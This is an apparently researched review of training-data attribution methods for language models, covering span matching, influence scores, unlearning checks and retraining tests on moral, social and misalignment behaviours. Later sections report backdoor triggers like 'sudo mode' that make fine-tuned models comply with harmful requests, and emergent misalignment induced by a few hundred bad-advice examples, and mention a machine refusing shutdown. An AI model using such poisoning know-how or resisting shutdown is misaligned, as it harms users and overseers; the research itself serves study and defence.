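Pretraining's large share of the matches is about what we would expect if they were spread evenly over the corpus. But post-training documents appear about 50 times as often as we would expect from their number, or 80 times as often as from their share of the tokens.

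This could mean that post-training taught the model how to talk about moral questions, which would fit the strong effects of fine-tuning on what assistants say about themselves. But post-training examples are also written in an assistant's voice, and many of the matched sequences are formatting, such as numbered steps and required field names. Recounting the shares without these sequences would help separate moral content from format. The balance also depends on the language, as the later stages supplied a larger share of the matches for Russian answers.

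### Why 3 percent overlap is weak evidence of abstraction

The overlap figure, which Farid and colleagues call "span density," probably measures matches per token, not the share of an answer that the model copied. They cap it at 0.05, and this OLMoTrace setting, which keeps one match for every 20 tokens, suggests that the figure counts matches. If so, a density of 0.031 means one highlight for every 32 tokens, however long the highlights are. Highlights of eight tokens each would then cover a quarter of the answer.

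A fully copied answer would hardly score higher. A match can't run past a full stop, so each copied sentence would count as one match, and an answer made of 25-token sentences would have a density of 0.04. If the measure is instead the share of tokens covered, a cap of 0.05 would keep it from rising much above 5 percent, however much the model copied. The similar figures across languages, and for right and wrong verdicts, may therefore reflect the setting more than the model.

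The low share of matches in the verdict is also to be expected, since the verdict is a single number and contains almost no text to match. A model could have memorised the answer people usually give to a dilemma and still show no overlap in the verdict.

An earlier version of the study used a different test on 75 English scenarios. The researchers used sentence embeddings to compare the meaning of the model's reasoning with that of the matched excerpts. Most cosine similarity scores were between 0.1 and 0.3, out of a maximum of 1, which the researchers took as a sign of abstraction. But unrelated documents that share a phrase would also score low. The sources in that version included Ai2's privacy policies, which the researchers' web scraper probably collected from links on the OLMoTrace page.

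A better measure would set a minimum length for matches, count all the text they cover and compare the result with human writing. Aerni, Rando and colleagues did this for ordinary requests, such as writing a tutorial or a film review, in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024). They counted strings of at least 50 characters that appeared word for word in a 10-terabyte collection of web text. On average, these strings made up 8 to 15 percent of the models' text, while the median for people doing comparable tasks was zero. Explanatory writing overlapped at least three times as much as creative writing.

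Aerni and colleagues also asked models to write news articles about events from before and after their training data ended. Overlap with the training text was almost twice as high for the earlier events, so the models had memorised some of the wording. But a good deal of overlap remained when no training document could have described the event, because news articles share many stock phrases. Moral explanations do too, so a similar test could compare the overlap in a model's answers to well-known dilemmas with that in its answers to newly invented ones.

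### What a match can establish

A match proves that a sequence of words was in the training data. Because the index covers all of that data, if a sentence in an answer has no full match, the model can't have copied it verbatim from the training text. An influence scan of a sample can't rule out such copying, even though these scans easily find famous quotations.

A match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer. Liu and colleagues warn against reading their results that way, and Farid and colleagues make the same point about matches. The model may have learned the phrase from thousands of other texts, or put it together from common words. When more than ten documents contain the phrase, the user sees only a random selection of them.

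Text matching also misses sources that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tests this on computer code by renaming the variables in a snippet and searching for the original. It measures performance by mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by the position of the first correct result, which is 1 if the correct result always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points lower than a competing method, because each new name broke the match into short pieces that many other files also contained.

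Changing the names in a parable would have a similar effect, and retelling it in new words could leave no matches. The method also can't detect a theme that two texts express in different words. A search for long shared sequences would probably have missed HAL's farewell, which Grosse and colleagues ranked first for the refusal to be shut down.

### Documents that state a fact and documents that influence it

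Searching for shared wording would be a useful shortcut if it found the most influential documents. In 2024, Chang and colleagues tested this for 5,415 facts, such as the country where a college is located. They searched their model's whole training corpus with both BM25 and TrackStar.

For each method, they used a second model to judge whether the top passages stated the fact. They then tested each of the top ten passages by training for one more step on it.

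| Method | Mean reciprocal rank of a passage stating the fact | Facts with such a passage in the top ten | Average gain in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11% |

BM25 was about twice as good at ranking a passage that stated the fact near the top, but TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability about two and a half times as much as BM25's did. The result was similar in a smaller search of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, where TrackStar's choices raised the probability by 0.90 percent, compared with 0.52 percent for sentences already known to state the fact.

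The most influential passages often supported a guess at the answer without stating it. When the model correctly named Addis Ababa as the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, TrackStar's top passage was about a professor in California also called Alemayehu. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam. Other passages were irrelevant, such as a podcast announcement returned for a question about the city where Cadillac was founded.

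Training a finished model on another statement of a fact it has already learned has little effect, so these results don't show that passages stating the fact were unimportant during the original training. TrackStar also selects passages by their gradients, which gives it an advantage in a test that uses a gradient step.

TrackStar's top passages contained the relevant fact more often as models grew from 154 million to 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and as each model trained on more text. Chang and colleagues suggest that more capable models rely more on passages that contain the answer. But even for the largest model, many of the most influential passages did not contain it.

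### From facts to moral verdicts

Shared wording is probably at least as poor a guide to influence for moral verdicts as it is for facts. A verdict can depend on general expectations, such as how often story characters who break promises turn out to be wrong, just as the model's guess about Addis Ababa depended on a first name.

The other half of Chang and colleagues' comparison is harder to apply to moral answers. They could check whether a passage stated the correct answer because the answers were matters of fact, such as whether a college is in the United States. A document can't settle whether a particular person may break a particular promise in the same way, and most documents never mention the case. Researchers could ask which texts support a verdict, but readers would disagree about many of them.

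Moral texts with opposing views also share wording. "The greatest good for the greatest number" appears in both defences of utilitarianism and attacks on it, and a debate page may contain both. OLMoTrace would return either kind of text for an answer that uses the phrase. The sign of an influence score would at least show whether a text made the model's verdict more or less likely.

Some moral answers are more like facts because the training text may state them directly. Many documents say that lying is wrong, and the scenarios in MoralExceptQA come from psychology studies, so the corpus may contain some of them along with what most participants thought. For these answers, larger models might rely more on texts that state the verdict, as they did with facts. A new dilemma has no such text, so the closest parallel is the pattern in Anthropic's scans, where larger models drew on passages that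 shared an idea with the answer instead of its words.

Chang and colleagues' one-step test could be adapted to moral verdicts without deciding which verdicts are true. Researchers could train OLMo for one more step on a matched document and measure the change in the log-probability of "permissible" relative to "not permissible". They could then compare that change with the changes produced by a random document and by a document on the same theme that shares no long phrase with the answer. If the same-theme document shifted the verdict as much as the matched document did, shared wording would explain little beyond what the theme already explains.

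## Attribution of social and moral test answers to regions of an open corpus

Influence scans and text searches return individual documents, which someone then has to read to find what they have in common. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (released June 2026, revised August 2026), Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues instead sorted the documents by topic and format first, then measured how much each group contributed. Glenn Matlin told Ai2 that the research aims for "a map that connects model behavior back to the kinds of training data" behind it.

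The study examines OLMo3-7B, one of Ai2's open-data models. The main tests measure whether the model understands people and science, and an appendix adds several tests of moral judgment.

### How the study divides the corpus

OLMo3-7B's pretraining corpus, Dolma 3, contains about 1.26 billion distinct documents. Matlin and colleagues used a pair of classifiers called WebOrganizer to assign each web page or PDF one of 24 topics, such as Health or Social Life, and one of 24 formats, such as News Article or Creative Writing. Each of the 576 combinations of topic and format is a corpus region. They did not classify the code, mathematics and reference works, so the results do not cover them.

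The regions differ enormously in size. Academic writing on science and technology makes up 44 million documents and 14 percent of the sorted text, while documentation about social life has only 436 documents. A random sample would have contained almost nothing from the smallest regions, so the researchers took up to 10,000 documents from each region, for a total of 5.68 million documents and about 10.5 billion tokens.

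They chose four multiple-choice tests that cross two subjects with two kinds of ability:

| | Social | Science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | SocialIQA, on what people in everyday situations want, feel or do | ARC-Challenge, on school science |
| Knowledge | MMLU Social Sciences | MMLU STEM |

MMLU is a large collection of exam questions. The researchers could use this design to see whether a difference between two tests came from the subject or from the kind of ability.

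They scored the documents with TrackStar, Chang and colleagues' gradient-similarity method. For each test, they averaged the gradients of the correct answers to all its questions, so each document got a single score per test. They then averaged the scores within each region and converted the averages to z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a region is above or below the average region. The z-scores can show which regions matter most for one test, but not whether pretraining data as a whole mattered more for one test than for another.

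### Why average over regions

Matlin and colleagues consider the scores of single documents too noisy to interpret. Averaging the scores of many documents reduces the noise. Suppose the true average influence of documents in one region is 0.02 higher than in another, but each document's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. If we compare one document from each region, the standard error of the difference is about 0.71, or 35 times the true difference. If we compare the averages of 10,000 documents from each, the standard error falls to 0.0071, about a third of the true difference.

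This suits influence that is spread thinly over many documents, such as a thousand stories about robots that beg for their lives.

But averaging removes only errors that differ from document to document. If TrackStar scores a certain style of text too highly, the average score of 10,000 such texts will be too high by the same amount. This is a risk because scaling each gradient to the same length favours very short texts.

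The groups also have to match the theme. WebOrganizer has no region for stories about machines or for arguments about promises. Its Literature topic covers philosophy, linguistics and literary criticism, while short stories and novels belong to the Creative Writing format, whatever their topic. So a high score for Literature doesn't necessarily mean the model learned from fiction.

### What supports social reasoning

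For the three comparison tests, the strongest support came from documentation (technical manuals, reference pages and source code). Support for SocialIQA was spread more evenly over topics and formats. Its highest-scoring formats were Customer Support (troubleshooting guides for a general audience), Documentation and FAQ. On average, Literature and Social Life had positive scores for SocialIQA and negative scores for the other three tests. Creative Writing was close to neutral, which is some evidence that the model did not learn about people mainly from stories.

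The researchers also compared whole profiles, treating each test as a list of 576 scores. SocialIQA's profile correlated at 0.06 with that of MMLU Social Sciences, 0.22 with ARC-Challenge and 0.09 with MMLU STEM. HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), the team's data page, gives the ARC-Challenge figure as 0.21. The other three tests' profiles correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.86, although a caption in the June version gives 0.53 as the lowest.

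Matlin and colleagues conclude that social reasoning draws on different parts of the corpus than STEM reasoning does, and that the split between social and STEM tests is sharper for reasoning than for knowledge. The topic whose average z-score differed most between the two reasoning tests was Literature, with a difference of 0.91. For the two knowledge tests, it was Software Development, with a difference of 0.63.

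### How much depends on one region

One region, the combination of Literature and Customer Support, stands out in these results. Matlin and colleagues report a z-score of +16.0 for it on SocialIQA, compared with −7.3 on MMLU Social Sciences, −1.9 on ARC-Challenge and −5.8 on MMLU STEM. They describe its documents as short, conversational questions and answers for book clubs. The documents average 245 words and often use "I" and "you".

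The researchers say that a single region does not drive their result, but the published z-scores suggest that this one accounts for much of it. The squares of a test's 576 z-scores add up to 576, and this region's z-score of 16 contributes 256 of that, or 44 percent of the variation in SocialIQA's profile. Leaving the region out would raise SocialIQA's correlations with the other tests from 0.06–0.22 to about 0.35–0.37. SocialIQA would still differ most from the other tests, but by a smaller margin.

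Other findings depend on this region even more. A topic's average covers 24 regions, so this one accounts for about 0.75 of the 0.91 difference between SocialIQA and ARC-Challenge for Literature. The next largest difference between the reasoning tests is 0.67, for Travel, only slightly more than the 0.63 for the knowledge tests. Without the book-club pages, there is little sign that the split is sharper for reasoning. Customer Support would also no longer be SocialIQA's top format, falling from 1.07 to about 0.42, just below Documentation at 0.44.

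The finding for Social Life is more certain than the one for Literature. Social Life's average z-score is 0.59 higher for SocialIQA than for the other tests, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.33 to 0.85. The interval for Literature is 0.01 to 2.94.

Discussions of novels could plausibly teach a model about people, since they often concern what characters want and why they act as they do. The region also scored far higher for the SocialIQA questions that the model got right (+17.6) than for those it got wrong (+4.5). But if many of the pages come from a few websites and share a template, their scores may share an error that averaging can't remove.

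Even if the score is accurate, this region can't be where the model learned most of its social reasoning. The corpus contains only about 34,000 such documents, compared with 10.7 million pieces of creative writing on Literature. With about 315 times as many documents, the creative writing would contribute as much in total with a z-score of only about 0.05. When Matlin and colleagues weighted the regions by the amount of text they hold, technical texts and tutorials contributed the most to SocialIQA. Someone who wants to know what shaped a model's attitudes usually needs the weighted scores, because they measure each region's total contribution rather than its influence per document.

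### Moral tests

The appendix applies the same method to a wider set of tests, including four on moral questions. In MORABLES, the model gives the moral of a short fable, and the MMLU questions cover moral and humanities subjects. The other two, ETHICS and MoralExceptQA, are among the collections Farid and colleagues used in their text-matching study.

Matlin and colleagues first checked whether the model could do each test, since there is little point in tracing an ability it lacks. They then ranked the regions twice, once by the average score of all their documents and once using only the documents that scored highest for the test.

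| Test | Questions | Accuracy | Chance | Top region by average score | Top region among the highest-scoring documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU moral and humanities | 1,652 | 53.3% | 25% | Literature, Customer Support | Travel, press releases |
| ETHICS without its justice part | 17,263 | 56.6% | 50% | Industrial, Documentation | Adult Content, Customer Support |
| MoralExceptQA | 148 | 63.5% | 50% | Social Life, Documentation | Software Development, Tutorial |
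| MORABLES | 709 | 26.0% | 20% | Politics, Legal Notices | Software Development, spam and ads |

Only the MMLU result is well above chance, and the researchers treat the other three tests as secondary evidence. They set aside the justice part of ETHICS because the model got 42.6 percent of the questions right, which is worse than guessing.

The scores trace the correct answer to each question, even when the model chose another. The model got 74 percent of the MORABLES questions wrong, so most of the answers traced for that test were not its own. For a value-laden output, we would usually want to trace the answer the model actually gave, even if most people would reject it.

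### Sources or artefacts?

A model seems unlikely to learn about ethics from troubleshooting guides about adult content, or about fables from software spam. The top region also differs between the two rankings for all four moral tests.

By average score, the top 20 regions for ETHICS, MORABLES and the MMLU moral questions consist mostly of documentation, legal notices, academic writing and structured data. But many of the same regions support the science tests, used as controls, just as strongly. Documentation about politics, for instance, has an average z-score of 3.47 across the social and moral tests and 3.57 across the science tests. Legal notices about industry score 2.49 and 4.63, respectively.

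Individual documents also recur across tests. One tutorial about adult content ranked very highly for six: working out what a pronoun refers to, following a negotiation, understanding implied meaning, answering moral exam questions, judging ethical cases and interpreting fables. A software product page ranked very highly for five tests. Matlin and colleagues list such documents by number without printing their text, but HCAI-Lab has published scores for each document, so other researchers could look them up.

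Some of this overlap may reflect a general skill, since the tests here share very little except their multiple-choice format. Ruis and colleagues found that the same documents influenced many slope calculations, and took this as a sign that the model had learned a general procedure. A legal notice or a manual might similarly help a model follow careful, structured text, which is useful in any exam. These documents would then contribute to the test results by teaching exam technique rather than moral judgment.

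Other results suggest that some of the rankings reflect error. Literature and Customer Support is also the top region for the justice part of ETHICS, which the model fails, so a region can rank high even when the model shows no ability that the region could explain. The top region for MoralExceptQA is documentation about social life, which seems relevant but has only 436 documents, the fewest of any region, so random errors in its average should be nearly five times as large as in a region with 10,000. The same region ranks second for the justice questions and for another set of questions on which the model does no better than chance. MoralExceptQA's second region, news articles about social life, is a more believable source because it has a full sample.

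The highest-scoring documents look even less reliable. Across 11 tests with very different content and accuracy, the average score in the top region was always between 0.021 and 0.023. Random errors could produce such a narrow range, because the largest of millions of random scores would be about the same size for every test. TrackStar's score scaling might also contribute, so this evidence is only suggestive.

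The moral rankings are therefore a poor basis for claims about where OLMo3-7B learned its moral views. A cleaner test would score the difference in log-probability between the correct answer and a wrong answer to the same question. Influence that came only from the multiple-choice format should then largely cancel out. HCAI-Lab has also published the stored document gradients, which took about 20,000 of the study's 37,000 GPU-hours to compute. Researchers can reuse them for any new question, including whether a model consents to being shut down, so such tests need fairly little additional compute.

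### Checking the scores by unlearning

Matlin and colleagues used unlearning to test whether the high-scoring documents mattered. They trained the finished model to predict a chosen set of documents less well, while training it on a broad sample of other text to protect its remaining abilities. Each training step subtracts the gradient of the documents to forget from the gradient of the documents to retain, after scaling both to the same length:

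update = g(retain) / ‖g(retain)‖ − g(forget) / ‖g(forget)‖

The scaling kept either goal from dominating the other. Training ended when the model predicted the chosen documents no better than the original model had predicted shuffled versions of them. It also ended if the model lost more than a tenth of its accuracy on a set of MMLU questions, or after 5,000 steps.

For each test and each of the 24 topics, the researchers made the model forget the 200 highest-scoring documents and compared the damage with that from forgetting random documents on the same topic. They did this three times, for 72 comparisons per test.

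| Test | Accuracy before unlearning | Median extra loss from forgetting high-scoring documents | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 80.3% | 1.60 points | 1.30 to 2.20 |
| MMLU STEM | 59.7% | 0.20 points | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 75.2% | 0.17 points | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.4% | −0.26 points | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The effect is clear for SocialIQA, weak for MMLU STEM and not statistically significant for MMLU Social Sciences. For ARC-Challenge, forgetting the high-scoring documents did slightly less damage than forgetting random ones. According to the June version, the random sets were the same size as the targeted ones, but HCAI-Lab reports 1,000 random documents for each comparison. If the larger figure is right, forgetting 200 high-scoring documents damaged SocialIQA performance more than forgetting 1,000 random ones.

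The SocialIQA result supports the scores, but this way of checking them favours TrackStar, which selects documents whose gradients point in a similar direction to the gradient of the test answers. Training the model away from those documents should therefore push it away from the test answers too, wherever it first learned them. The lack of a clear effect on the other three tests is harder to explain if the scores are accurate.

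Unlearning can show that a model uses the same abilities for a set of documents as for a test, but it does not show what would have happened if the model had never read those documents. Leaving 200 documents out of a corpus of 1.26 billion would almost certainly change nothing measurable. Unlearning them has a larger effect because it weakens abilities that the model also uses for many other texts, and the model may have acquired those abilities from other documents.

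This check also doesn't test the study's main claim, the map of which regions matter most, because it holds the topic fixed and tests only the ranking of documents within it. Matlin and colleagues tested the map more directly by making the model forget 2,000 documents from one topic at a time. The effects were modest. Forgetting Education & Jobs documents did the most damage on average, including a loss of 2.7 points on SocialIQA. But forgetting random documents from the whole corpus did about as much damage as forgetting documents from many of the single topics, and on ARC-Challenge it did more damage than most of them.

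Documentation about industry is the top region for both MMLU tests, yet making the model forget high-scoring Industrial documents barely affected its performance on either. The same region ranks first for ETHICS and second for the MMLU moral questions, so there is good reason to doubt that it matters much for them either. Matlin and colleagues conclude that attribution scores imperfectly predict how much unlearning will damage an ability.

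### Where attribution and unlearning disagree

No moral test was included in the unlearning experiments. The closest evidence concerns theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. Matlin and colleagues used three parts of ToMBench, which test whether a model can understand hints, recognise social blunders and interpret puzzling behaviour in short stories.

 

Making the model forget documents about Social Life, such as family, friends and relationships, reduced its accuracy on these questions by 24.4 points more than a control run did (95 percent confidence interval, 10.8 to 38.0). On the study's main accuracy measure, the loss was 12.3 points. Forgetting documents about science and mathematics had almost no effect on the same questions, so unlearning alone doesn't explain the loss. Some parts of ToMBench are insensitive because they are too easy for the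 model, but Social Life still had a much larger effect than the other 23 topics.

The attribution scores did not predict the unlearning results. Unlearning pointed to writing about people's relationships, but the Social Life topic ranked only around the middle by attribution. Across all 24 topics, the correlation between the two rankings was about zero. The three regions with the highest average attribution scores for ToMBench were documentation about health, politics and industry.

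The rankings for the moral tests look much like ToMBench's. If a ranking dominated by documentation missed the topic that mattered most for noticing a social blunder, a similar ranking could easily miss what matters for judging a broken promise.

Unlearning would be a useful next step for moral questions, but accuracy on these tests has little room to fall. On ETHICS, the model scores only 6.6 points above chance, so even a complete loss of the ability would be hard to distinguish from the damage unlearning ordinarily causes. On the MMLU moral questions, the margin is 28 points. Tracking whether the model's moral judgments change, and in which direction, would be more informative, since a model's values can change without lowering its accuracy.

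### Other models and earlier stages of training

For the August revision, Matlin and colleagues repeated the work on two other open-data models. Comma v0.1 was trained on the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, and DCLM-Baseline-7B was trained on the DataComp-LM corpus. The researchers report that unlearning again had a selective effect on both models, but that the map of influential regions was specific to each model and its corpus.

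The finding that book-club pages are important therefore applies to OLMo3-7B and Dolma 3, not to language models in general. This agrees with the near-zero correlation that Ruis and colleagues found between the scores of two models from the same developer. Tracing a closed model's moral answers through a substitute corpus is also risky, since even the kinds of text that matter may differ.

Attribution scores may also depend on the stage of training at which they are computed. Nishida and colleagues (2026) report that literature matters earlier in pretraining and STEM text later. Matlin and colleagues computed their scores on the finished model, where texts whose content it learned early and thoroughly may produce only small gradients. If a model gets much of its understanding of people from literature early in training, scores from the end of training could understate literature's role and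 overstate that of the technical documents that dominate the moral rankings.

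## Checking attributions by retraining on altered fine-tuning data

Researchers use unlearning as a substitute for retraining without the documents, because repeating pretraining takes too much compute. In fine-tuning, they can do the retraining. They train a model on a few thousand examples, score each example's influence on some behaviour, delete the highest-scoring ones, and retrain from the same starting point. If the behaviour changes more than it does after random deletions, the high-scoring examples did influence it.

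Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 dialogues for *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods. This took roughly 24 hours on an A6000 chip, whereas each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours on faster chips. Most of the difference comes from the small dataset, and some comes from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. Researchers still usually remove examples in groups to limit the number of runs.

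Success in fine-tuning would not prove that influence scores work in pretraining. A fine-tuning run is short and can always start from the same model, which avoids much of the mismatch that Bae and colleagues traced to retraining from random parameters. Each example is also a far larger share of the data. Scores that fail in fine-tuning might still work in pretraining, because a small dataset makes the result depend more on the path the optimizer takes.

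Fine-tuning on bad advice can make a model behave like a villain, though the model probably learned during pretraining what villains are like. Retraining on altered fine-tuning data can show which pieces of advice brought out the behaviour, but not which novels or web pages taught the model about villains.

### An early negative result

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, concluded that influence functions perform poorly in most settings. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B with LoRA and set three tasks:

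- **Harmful examples.** They mixed 20 answers to harmful requests with ordinary instructions. When the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer, the method had to trace it to the harmful examples.
- **Classes.** The model labelled emotions, transformed sentences or solved arithmetic problems, and the method had to find training examples of the same class as the test question.
- **Backdoors.** Phrases such as "sudo mode" made the model comply with harmful requests, and the method had to find the training examples that contained the same phrase.

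They tested the plain gradient dot product, LiSSA, and DataInf, a fast approximation of influence functions. The baseline was representation similarity, which compares the model's internal activations for two texts without using gradients. The table shows how often the top-ranked example was of the right kind for Llama 2 7B.

| Task | Three gradient methods | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|
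| Harmful examples, half of the data | 92.5–95.0% | 97.5% |
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% |
| Emotions | 26.7–33.2% | 88.5% |
| Sentence transformations | 14.0–39.0% | 100% |
| Arithmetic | 98.0–99.0% | 100% |
| Backdoor with one trigger | 72.0–73.0% | 100% |
| Backdoor with five triggers | 26.0–42.6% | 100% |

The 0.1 percent score in the second row is the most damaging, because choosing at random would succeed 8 percent of the time. Something pushed a benign example to the top almost every time. An example with an unusually large gradient could do this. Long passages did so in Chang and colleagues' tests without scaling. For an answer about insider trading, both LiSSA and the dot product ranked an explanation of linear regression first.

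Li and colleagues mostly measured whether a method found similar examples, which may not be the influential ones. For example, a sad sentence might help a model label a happy one by showing the contrast. But the harmful examples clearly mattered as a group. Llama 2 complied with 0.48 percent of harmful requests after fine-tuning on benign data alone, and 90.48 percent after fine-tuning on the mixture of benign and harmful data.

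They also fine-tuned the models on only the examples each method selected. On emotions and sentence transformations, the examples chosen by representation similarity produced better models than those chosen by the gradient methods. On arithmetic, all the methods did about equally well.

### The three causes

Li and colleagues first blame errors in approximating the inverse Hessian. In a direction with curvature *h*, the damped inverse multiplies the gradient by 1/(*h* + λ). If *h* is much smaller than λ, this factor is about 1/λ, and if that holds in every direction, the curvature correction only rescales the gradient. They argue that fine-tuned language models come close to this case because their curvature is near zero in most directions.

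A few steep directions can still matter a great deal. If λ is 0.1 and *h* is 10, the correct factor is about 0.1, whereas 1/λ is 10. Li and colleagues illustrate their argument with random matrices rather than the curvature of a real model. LiSSA and the dot product scored almost the same in their tests, which suggests that the correction had little effect there. They did not test EK-FAC.

The second cause is that fine-tuning may stop before the loss converges to a minimum. The gradient methods' accuracy rose and fell during training, while representation similarity stayed accurate.

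The third cause, which Li and colleagues consider the most fundamental, is that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which may not reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful data and fine-tuning on benign data each moved Llama 2's parameters by about 0.13, but only the harmful data destroyed its safety training. This is a weak objection to influence functions, because their scores also depend on the direction in which the parameters move.

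### Finding harmful examples and removing them

DATE-LM separates recognising a harmful example from identifying one whose removal changes the model, two abilities that Li and colleagues' main tests combine. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary dialogues. They measured detection with the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and below 0.01 for a random one.

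WildGuard, a language model trained to classify harmful requests and answers, scored 0.827. LESS, a gradient-similarity method, scored between 0.63 and 0.70 depending on the model being traced, and EK-FAC scored about 0.57 and 0.61 on the two smaller models. When the ordinary data also included refusals of harmful requests, LESS fell to between 0.37 and 0.52, while WildGuard's score barely changed. The gradient methods often misidentified refusals as harmful compliance because their styles were similar. The same error would be serious for value-laden outputs, since a story in which a machine accepts shutdown may closely resemble one in which it pleads not to be shut down.

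But the ranking of the methods changed after retraining. For each method, Jiao and colleagues deleted the 30 examples it ranked as most unsafe and retrained the models. Across three models and three unsafe datasets, deleting LESS's choices always resulted in the fewest fully harmful answers. With Llama 3.1 8B and one of the datasets, the rate of these answers was 40.7 percent before any deletions, 27.3 percent after deleting WildGuard's choices and 22.7 percent after deleting LESS's.

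These retraining results are noisy. Deleting the examples selected by representation similarity from another dataset raised Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful answers from 60 to 74 percent, which is hard to explain except by chance. The held-out sets contained only 10 to 30 prompts, and the reported averages are over repeated answers, not repeated training runs.

A test on facts showed the same pattern more clearly. BM25, the search-engine formula, scored 0.850 out of 1 for placing a sentence that stated the fact near the top of its ranking, while LESS scored 0.010. Jiao and colleagues removed the top ten sentences chosen by each method and retrained Llama 3.1 8B. The model still gave the right answer 39.3 percent of the time without BM25's choices, but only 29.3 percent without LESS's. This agrees with Chang and colleagues' comparison of BM25 and TrackStar, which used one extra training step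 instead of retraining.

Jiao and colleagues normally used prepared harmful answers as queries, but tracing what a model actually said means using answers it generated. When Jiao and colleagues used unsafe answers generated by a 1-billion-parameter model, LESS's detection score on one dataset fell from 1.000 to 0.002, no better than chance. They suggest that such answers give noisy gradients.

### Emergent misalignment as a test case

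Emergent misalignment suits this kind of test because a small, known dataset changes a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the data. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models they had fine-tuned on code with security flaws gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Other researchers have produced the same effect with wrong medical advice and with examples of cheating on a task to earn a reward.

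Training on harmless versions of the same datasets doesn't have a comparable effect, so further training alone doesn't explain the misalignment. The misalignment also disappears if the training prompts say that the insecure code is for educational purposes. One explanation is that the model already has a representation of a harmful character from earlier training, and acting more like that character is an easy way to predict the bad examples. Strengthening features linked to such a character makes the model more misaligned, while weakening them reduces the misalignment but doesn't remove it completely.

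In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied whether all the bad examples contribute equally. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and repeated this with bad advice about cars and education. They then asked each model 44 questions, ten times each. Some questions were practical, such as how to deal with a pan of burning oil. Others were about values, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, or whether humans should always control AI systems.

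Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 9 for its alignment with human values, and answers below 3 counted as misaligned. Before fine-tuning, more than 95 percent of OLMo's answers were aligned. After fine-tuning on the career advice, about 45 percent were misaligned.

The query combined all these answers. For each question, Paulo and colleagues compared every answer's rating with that question's average. If the average was 5, an answer rated 2 counted towards misalignment and an answer rated 8 counted equally against it. Anything the answers shared, such as being in English, largely cancelled out. This comparison resembles the contrast between refusal and consent that could separate a decision from its wording in the shutdown query. It may also explain why the model's own answers worked as queries here, though they failed in DATE-LM.

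They scored the examples with EK-FAC and with gradient cosine similarity, removed a fifth of the data at a time, and retrained. They trained 12 models for each condition, using four random initialisations of the added weights and three orderings of the data.

| Examples removed from the career advice | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random fifth | about 45% |
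| The most influential fifth | about 40% |
| The least influential fifth | almost 55% |
| The most harmful fifth according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| The least harmful fifth according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The scores clearly help predict the effect of retraining. The results of removing the most and the least influential fifth of the examples differ by about 15 points, and Paulo and colleagues found similar gaps with the other two datasets. Repeating some of the remaining examples to keep the amount of training constant made almost no difference. EK-FAC did only slightly better than cosine similarity.

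### A small part of the data is enough

Removing the most influential fifth of the data lowered misalignment by only five points, so the effect does not depend on a few examples. But a small part of the data can produce it: when Paulo and colleagues trained on a random 5 percent (295 examples), the model became slightly more misaligned than it did with the whole dataset. When they trained on a selected 5 percent, the misalignment rate ranged from about 20 percent to 60 percent, depending on the selection.

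As with interchangeable documents, no particular example is needed to misalign the model, and any of many small sets is enough. A developer who deleted the worst 5 percent of such a dataset would still have a misaligned model, and an attacker might need only a few hundred examples to produce one.

Training on 1 percent of the data, or 59 examples, was not enough to reproduce the misalignment, but this run lasted only four batches and ended while the learning rate was still rising towards its maximum. When the researchers repeated the examples to match the number of updates in full training, the most influential 1 percent reproduced most of the misalignment, while the least influential 1 percent barely raised it.

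They also divided the ranking into tenths and trained a separate set of models on each. Compared with training on a random tenth, training on the most influential tenth raised the misalignment rate by about 20 points, and training on the least influential tenth lowered it by about 20. In between, the rate mostly followed the ranking. The scores are therefore informative across the whole dataset, not just for a few extreme examples.

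Part of the difference may come from how well the models learned the task. Models trained on the least influential fifth gave bad career advice slightly less than 80 percent of the time, compared with about 95 percent for models trained on the full dataset. Some low-scoring examples may be less effective at teaching a model to give bad advice, whatever their effect on its wider values.

### Harmfulness and influence

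Every example in the main experiment was bad advice, which made the examples hard for WildGuard to rank because it could only use its confidence that they were harmful. So Paulo and colleagues also tested a mixture of half good and half bad advice. WildGuard ranked a randomly chosen bad example above a randomly chosen good one 99.98 percent of the time, compared with 91.71 percent for EK-FAC. But removing the examples EK-FAC selected led to slightly less misalignment than removing WildGuard's, even though EK-FAC's included more good advice.

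As in DATE-LM, the method that was worse at recognising bad examples was better at finding the ones that influenced the model's behaviour. Its advantage was small here, and a developer who only wants to remove bad advice could use WildGuard, which takes less compute. Attribution is more useful when all the examples in a dataset look equally objectionable or equally innocent.

The highest-scoring career advice is often absurd. One answer tells a paralegal who wants to work in technology to learn outdated programming languages or get a certificate in typewriting. Another suggests explaining an employment gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. The lowest-scoring advice is often just unhelpful, such as recommending a beginner's course to a software engineer with 14 years of experience.

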